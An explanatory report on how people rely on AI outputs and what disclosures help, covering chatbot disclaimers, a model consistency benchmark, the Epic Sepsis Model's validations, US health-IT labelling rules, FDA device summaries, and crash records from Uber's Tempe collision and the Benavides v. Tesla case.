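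The wording a chatbot uses to express certainty strongly affects whether people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Because people react so strongly, the harm from misplaced certainty could outweigh the benefit of well-placed doubt. Some users also want to know where an expression of doubt comes from. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of medical questions, several participants complained that they could not tell how the interface produced its certainty values, while others said they simply trusted the AI.

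### General disclaimers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), a trial presented at a computing conference in 2025, compared a general disclaimer with other ways of discouraging over-reliance. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. Recording the first answer is a strength of the design. Kim and colleagues' experiment lacked this step, so someone who agreed with the AI might have reached the same answer anyway.

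The researchers randomly assigned participants to see one of four versions of the advice:

- the advice as it stood;
- the advice with a standing disclaimer that encouraged people to verify it;
- the advice with the words the model was least certain of highlighted;
- the reasoning without the answer, which participants had to work out for themselves.

The three interventions reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected more good advice, as in the invented example. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. This may be because a logic question contains everything a person needs to check the advice, whereas many of the beans in a jar are hidden. Highlighting had the least effect. It marks words to which the model gave a low probability, which can be unusual wording rather than doubtful facts.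 Leaving out the answer made people better at relying on themselves but much slower.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. In one experiment they describe, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. However, Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance.

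Specific statements about a chatbot's limits leave users with less to check. A user who learns that a chatbot often gets refund deadlines wrong can look those up, rather than checking everything because of a general warning that it makes mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues make a similar point about source citations, which have reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. But they found no study that varied the subject matter to see whether people check error-prone topics more carefully, so part of the case for specific statements is still untested.

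Users may not learn from experience where an AI system is unreliable, either. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work with an AI that drew diagrams and made errors at a rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although failure on an easy task might seem more alarming.

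A general notice might still protect the organisation that displays it, but Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is limited too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### The disappearing medical disclaimer

Some developers' models have largely stopped including disclaimers in medical answers, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025). In early 2025, the researchers put 500 common patient questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted answers with an explicit statement that the model is not a medical professional or that its answer does not replace professional advice. These made up 26.3% of answers from the 2022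 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

The trend's starting point is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also used the interface for software developers, so they would have missed any notice shown around the chat window of a consumer app. They did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* counted both, and found at least one of them in 99% of answers.

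For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second figure seems inconsistent with their own results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included disclaimers with 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin images. A simple average of the four 2025 models across the three image types is about 10%, which would still be a fall, but a smaller one than reported.

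Other counts vary widely with the task and the prompt. Sharma and colleagues found almost no disclaimers from late-2024 versions of GPT-4o, but *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested newer models on low back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers about images.

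Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. The trials give little reason to expect much from putting a disclaimer in every answer. Adapting disclaimers to the seriousness of the case is more promising, but current disclaimers don't reliably reflect danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached them to 80.7% of its mental health answers but 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can also be fatal. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 gave disclaimers in a case and how often its answers were harmful. Image models did somewhat better in Sharma and colleagues' tests, where high-risk images drew more disclaimers than low-risk ones.

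### What a statement of limits should measure

To write a specific statement, someone has to find out where the system fails. Developers usually report accuracy on a single try, which can hide a good deal. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark from Google, measured whether models get easy questions right every time. It contains 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times on 18 models and calculated, among other things:

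- single-try accuracy, the share of runs that were correct;
- repeat consistency, the probability that four runs drawn from the six were all correct;
- family consistency, the probability that four runs on each of the four variants, 16 in all, were correct.

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, its single-try accuracy is 83%. Its repeat consistency is 33%, because five of the 15 ways to choose four runs from six avoid the failed run. Family consistency is the product of the four variants' repeat consistencies. A model that is perfect on three variants and right five times out of six on the fourth has a single-try accuracy of 96% over the family, but a family consistency of 33%.

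| Model | Single try | Repeats | Repeats and variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Single-try accuracy is enough to estimate how many errors a model will make in 1,000 similar questions. The stricter measures matter because people generalise from what they have seen. An office manager who watches a model read one invoice correctly will assume that it can read the next, and family consistency tests that assumption. Family consistency also matters when a job has many steps and one error spoils the result.

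Comparing the columns shows whether a model's errors are random or repeated. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, with a 2.2% chance on each run, it would answer a question correctly on all 16 runs only about 70% of the time. The actual figure is 92.4%, because the model tends to fail the same few questions repeatedly. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family consistency came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Providers can warn users about repeatable failures once testers have found them, but intermittent failures are harder to describe, so users need a second check for those.

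Users are unlikely to guess a model's weak spots from what they find hard themselves. People did best on the visual questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on the visual questions. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. A warning that a model "may miscount overlapping objects in photographs" would therefore be more useful than one that it "may make mistakes".

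A good statement would also specify the model's settings. At its low-effort setting, which allows less computation before an answer, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy fell by only three points, to 94.9%, but its family consistency fell to 74.3%. The statement would also report whether the model hedges more often when it is wrong. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the failed cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not count hedges in correct answers, so users still don't know whether a hedge from any of these models is a sign of error.

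These percentages are not everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. They did not test people on repeats or variants, so it is unknown how consistent people would be. On the original questions, people working without tools were right 90.8% of the time on a single try, which is below the best models. An insurer that wants to warn its staff about misread claim forms would have to run the same kind of test on its own forms, with several versions of each and several runs per version.

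## Hospital sepsis alerts: testing and labelling in place of explanation

Doctors often use treatments that nobody can fully explain, provided trials show that they work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that hospitals should judge AI models the same way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood. Medical theories have often turned out to be wrong, so London trusts careful measurement of results more than plausible explanations of them. On this view, a hospital should choose an accurate black-box model over a readable one that is less accurate.

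London's argument depends on someone doing the tests. Before a large independent test appeared, hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a black-box model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

### The case for testing, and two replies

Two papers from 2021 add that the explanations available for medical AI may reassure doctors without informing them. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam discuss heat maps laid over chest X-rays. A map may show which part of a lung a model relied on, but not which feature there affected its output. Doctors tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for. The paper recommends rigorous validation instead.

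Babic, Gerke and colleagues say in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* that post-hoc explanations provide "ersatz understanding" and that two very similar patients can receive quite different explanations. They want regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness, and to consider requiring clinical trials for more AI products.

One objection to the comparison with drugs is that a drug is the same compound in every hospital, but a model depends on what each hospital records and when. If one laboratory returns blood results in 30 minutes and another takes three hours, the same model works from different information in each place. The review *Transforming sepsis management* lists differences in patients, practices and data quality among the reasons sepsis models that do well in research can perform inconsistently elsewhere. London could accept retesting the model at each hospital as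 a remedy, but knowing how a model works would also help people predict where it will fail.

The other reply is about exceptional patients, such as one whose heart races because of a long-standing rhythm disorder. A nurse who knew that heart rate accounted for most of this patient's high sepsis score could discount it, but the score alone does not show this.

Caruana and colleagues describe a real case of this kind in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers predicting deaths from pneumonia noticed that a readable model rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Testing against past records would have confirmed the prediction, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have endangered them. The researchers decided against using their most accurate model,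 a neural network, because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

A clinical trial could expose this danger, unlike a test of accuracy on old records, because it compares what happens to patients with and without the model. If hospitals took London's comparison with drugs literally, they would need such trials, and few medical AI products have had one.

### What the Epic Sepsis Model did

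Doctors need to treat sepsis quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model calculated a score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, and staff received an alert when the score passed a threshold.

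The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which keeps the weights on its inputs from growing too large. Doctors could in principle have read the formula, but Epic kept it proprietary. The opacity was therefore largely due to secrecy, as with COMPAS, the risk score in the Wisconsin case.

Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published their external validation in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The team identified sepsis using clinical criteria as well as diagnosis codes, and treated a score of 6 or higher as an alert. Their published counts give this table:

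| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model identified 843 of the 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its AUC was 0.63, so it would rank a patient with sepsis below one without it more than a third of the time. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

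The software flagged 6,971 patients, of whom 843 had sepsis. Even if it alerted staff only once per stay, they would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis, 660 did not need the alert because doctors had already given them antibiotics on time. The alert might have prompted earlier treatment for the other 183, or about one in every 38 patients flagged.

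### Why Epic and Michigan got different figures

Epic disputed the findings, objecting that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold, which would be expected to cause more false alarms. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that Epic also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among people with sepsis. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed even more than two-thirds of cases, and its AUC would have been the same.

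Another disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which Singh considered imprecise because hospitals and departments bill differently. Singh nevertheless accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under that definition. The two AUC figures can both be correct because they measure how well the model predicts two different things. A hospital that saw only Epic's figures could not have known that they measured how well the model predicted billing codes.

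The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so they learn little from a score that rises afterwards. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults that measured this effect. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

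The case for testing over explanation looks weaker here, because validation revealed the problem only after years of use. If Epic had published the formula in 2018, outside researchers could have seen the antibiotic inputs immediately and asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or detecting that doctors suspected it.

Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first version produced AUC values from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The highest value matches Epic's own figure, so a hospital could have found a sound study to support either a favourable or an unfavourable view of the model.

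An inaccurate alert can still help patients if staff respond to it well. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in an emergency department at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. Roughly half of the 598 patients received standard care. For the others, an early warning system in the hospital's Epic software flagged the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in this group, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care, and these patients spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5). The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so it doesn't show how much the score contributed, but it is closer to the kind of evidence London has in mind than any AUC.

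### The second version

Epic released a replacement in 2022, a gradient-boosted tree model. The model adds up the results of many small decision trees and is much harder to interpret than a regression. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare workloads, the researchers set each model's threshold at each site so that it caught 60% of cases. The old version then flagged 7 to 14 patients for each one who had sepsis, and the new version flagged 4 to 8.

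Epic changed the definition of sepsis and added local training when it changed the type of model, so the less readable model's greater accuracy supports London less than it seems to. Nobody has shown that a readable formula with the same improvements would do worse, which is the comparison needed to test Rudin's case for interpretable models.

The results also show how much local conditions matter:

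| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

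Michigan has to lower its threshold to 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied Emory's threshold of 37. The 12-hour figures are higher than the number of flagged patients per case because the researchers counted every score above the threshold, and a patient can have dozens of scores. Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

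Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. Patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count therefore had no usable score, and the researchers excluded them. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 69.9%, or about 42% of all cases. A statement of limitations should include both detection rates, since a doctor who hears "60%" will probably assume that it covers all sepsis cases.

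Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives. The model was already in use during the study, and its alerts may have led doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis relies on. This could have made the model look more accurate than it was. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

According to Epic's figures for August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the 2021 findings were published. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the new model on its own patients, but many hospitals don't validate their models this way. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025),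 a survey, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias.

### Can an explanation protect a doctor from a bad model?

If many hospitals don't test their models, explanations might still help doctors notice a faulty one. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read nine written cases, with X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

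Participants saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model for some cases and, for others, from a model the researchers had systematically biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw heat maps of the X-rays. With the biased model, these maps could mark areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned an attentive doctor.

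| | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not clearly protect participants from the biased model. The gain of about two points was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible. The harm from a biased model was far larger than the benefit from a good one. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to find bias before a model reaches the ward, where doctors may not notice it.

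This result supports Ghassemi and colleagues on heat maps, but it is weaker evidence about explanations in general. The study did not test a readable model or a list of inputs such as "antibiotics ordered two hours ago". The participants also worked online, with no patient to re-examine or colleague to ask.

### From a proposed label to a federal requirement

To plan its own tests, a hospital needs to know what the developer has already tested. Sendak, Gao and colleagues proposed a one-page "model facts" label for this in *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users with Model Facts Labels* (2020). Their example was a sepsis model from Duke University, where they worked. The label covers what the model predicts, where its data came from, how well it performed, how to use it and when not to. The Duke label warns against using the model in intensive care without further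 evaluation, because the developers had not trained or tested it on patients there. Doctors can see from this warning which patients to exclude, which they could not learn from a general notice that the model can make mistakes.

The US government made something similar compulsory for predictive tools supplied with certified health records software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs the certification programme. It is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to National Law Review. ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied.

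*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post on medical AI, summarises these attributes. They include who developed and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its training data, its known risks, how developers validated it, how well it performed and how they would monitor it. The requirement took effect in January 2025, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule did not require developers to test their models at outside hospitals, and those with no external validation could mark that information as unavailable.

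A label like this would have given hospitals some help with the first Epic model. An informed buyer could have seen that Epic used billing codes to define sepsis, or that it had no independent validation to offer. But the accuracy figures would presumably have been Epic's own, and the buyer would not have learned that the AUC at Michigan was 0.63 until someone tested the model there.

### The withdrawal of the requirement

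In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping both the source attributes and the risk-management duty in HTI-5, a broader deregulatory rule. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory position on AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The California Attorney General (2026) defended the requirement in a letter that compared the attributes to a nutrition label, and a large majority of public comments on the subject opposed removal.

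ONC published the proposal as a final rule on 28 October 2026 and kept the plan to withdraw the AI label. Most of the rule, including this change, takes effect on 28 December, so the label is still a legal requirement in early December 2026. ONC dropped many of its other planned cuts. It had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), but the final rule removes only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026).

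ONC's main reason is that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients. This is believable, and the experiments with general disclaimers give little reason to think that reading a label at the bedside would have changed much. Some commenters on the proposal replied that the labels are really for the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. ONC's evidence about clinicians does not rebut this. A purchasing committee may need to read the label only once, but its decision affects every patient the model scores.

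ONC also considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for federal rules against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic counters that many of the prediction tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's device review. The department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all of the rule's changes, so it does not show what the AI labels cost.

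Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large university hospital may well get them, and it probably has the staff to check them. Small hospitals are less likely to have the bargaining power or the statisticians, but under the federal rule they could get the same information as other hospitals.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to keep their own records of which alerts staff override and which outputs they reverse. Records from Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval for medical treatments show why this is useful. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the approval rate to 84%. Reviewers had therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI did not. Anyone could see from these figures, without understanding the model, that it was turning away many requests that clinicians would accept.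 The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit.

### What makers of authorised devices disclose

FDA review does not guarantee that a hospital can find the missing information either. The agency publishes a summary for most of the AI devices it authorises. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Their summaries omitted the study design for 46.7% of devices, the size of the training sample for 53.3% and the demographic make-up of the patients for 95.5%. Only six devices had data from a randomised trial.

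*Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices* (2025) gives 1,012 devices a score out of 17, with points for disclosing facts such as the source of the data and the accuracy of the model. The average was 3.3. Nearly half of the devices' summaries included no clinical study, and more than half included no measure of performance. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the United Kingdom published voluntary principles for good practice in 2021.

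These counts measure public disclosure. Manufacturers may have given the FDA much more in confidence, so a short public summary doesn't prove that a device lacks evidence. But hospitals cannot see the confidential files. A hospital with mostly elderly patients usually could not tell from the summary whether the manufacturer had tested the device on people over 80, and would have to ask the manufacturer or run its own test.

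## Automated driving: reconstructing a crash from recorded data

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had stored what its sensors detected, how its software classified each object and what the software planned to do next. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used these records to reconstruct the last six seconds before the impact and found several design faults, although nobody explained why the software failed to recognise a pedestrian. After later crashes involving Tesla and Cruise, victims' families and regulators struggled to get full records from the companies.

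### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber had added cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to the car, a Volvo XC90. Uber's software used these sensors to detect objects and classify each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted each object's path from a typical goal for its class, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane, and from the object's tracking history, meaning its previously detected positions. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

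Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software recorded about her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Standing still |
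| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
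| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the software holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alert sounds and the software begins a gradual slowdown |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. It was then about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph, a speed from which full braking could stop it in 2.1 seconds. But every time the software changed her classification, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software repeatedly treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build a new history, the software predicted that she would travel along the road like other traffic.

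If the pedestrian was walking at 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about six metres sideways in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency. Software that kept all her positions would have had a line of points leading into the car's lane, whether it classified her as a bicycle, a vehicle or an unknown object.

Uber had also not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. The software could predict such a crossing only from the person's movements, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they had encountered people crossing mid-block.

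The remaining faults concerned braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator. If it then calculated that braking within those limits could not prevent the collision, it did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

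Removing the one-second delay would probably not have saved Herzberg. At the permitted rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. Because the system had lost her tracking history, it had already missed the time when gentler braking would have worked.

### Testing the repairs and the operator's account

Engineers could also use the detailed record to replay the crash with different software. After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, to allow for people crossing mid-block, and to brake immediately in an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, and because the new software differed in several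 ways, the result does not show how much each change contributed.

The Volvo XC90 came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. In a separate simulation, Volvo tested 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its braking would have prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided some independent support by driving a standard XC90 towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

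Other records contradicted the operator. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash and her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's log showed no activity at that time. A streaming service's records showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes.

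The camera footage could have revealed the danger earlier. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber checked such footage and caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. But supervisors rarely checked it unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

### What the Tempe record could not explain

The log recorded that the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but not why. The darkness, the bicycle at her side and gaps in Uber's training data may all have contributed, but the NTSB did not test these possibilities. It wrote in its analysis only that identifying objects is "a challenging task" for any automated driving system.

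Another passage in the report seems to explain this, stating that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. This fits poorly with the board's own description of the software, which could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them the goal of crossing. The missing goal would explain a wrong prediction about someone the software had recognised as a pedestrian, but not why it took her for a vehicle.

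Uber could make the car safer without knowing why the classifications kept switching. The rule that discarded an object's history was ordinary, readable software, so an engineer could change it. The change made the car less dependent on correct classification, but it gave no assurance that the new software would recognise the next person with an unusual outline. Uber would have to establish that by testing.

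The investigation relied heavily on Uber's cooperation. Uber supplied the data set and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a Volvo director as members of the investigation group. The investigators checked Uber's data on speeds and other movements against the car's own Volvo recorders, and the two agreed. Uber was the only source for the most revealing part of the record, how its software had classified Herzberg, because the Volvo recorders held no data on this.

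Under US law, people who sue for damages also cannot use an NTSB report as evidence, so a bereaved family that sues has to obtain the underlying data itself.

### Benavides v. Tesla: five years to find the data

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot controls speed and steering, but Tesla tells drivers that they remain responsible. McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

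According to Electrek (2025), an electric-vehicle news site that drew on the trial transcripts, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" within about three minutes of the crash. The snapshot contained video, messages from the car's internal network and data from its event recorder. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. This was standard practice for Teslas, and it left the company with the only copy that anyone could easily read.

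Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation, that about two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's Autopilot and media computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, where the snapshot was stored, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

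The victims' side sued Tesla and asked for the snapshot. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla's position in early 2024 was that it had searched its servers and concluded that the car never sent a snapshot. Tesla also said it could not examine the car's computers because it understood that the Highway Patrol had them.

That summer, the plaintiffs' lawyers got the computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' technical adviser, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that this could start a software update and destroy the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed to let him work on a forensic copy. In October 2024, he found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot just after the crash.

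Accounts of what happened to Tesla's own copy differ. An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken action to delete it from the central database, but Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it.

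The hacker used the recovered data to make a video of what the car's software had detected. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the parked Tahoe. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued from the same video that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, but an attentive driver might have seen the end of the road well before the software detected the Tahoe. The data could show what the software detected and when, but the jury still had to decide how much responsibility a carmaker bears for a driver who looks away.

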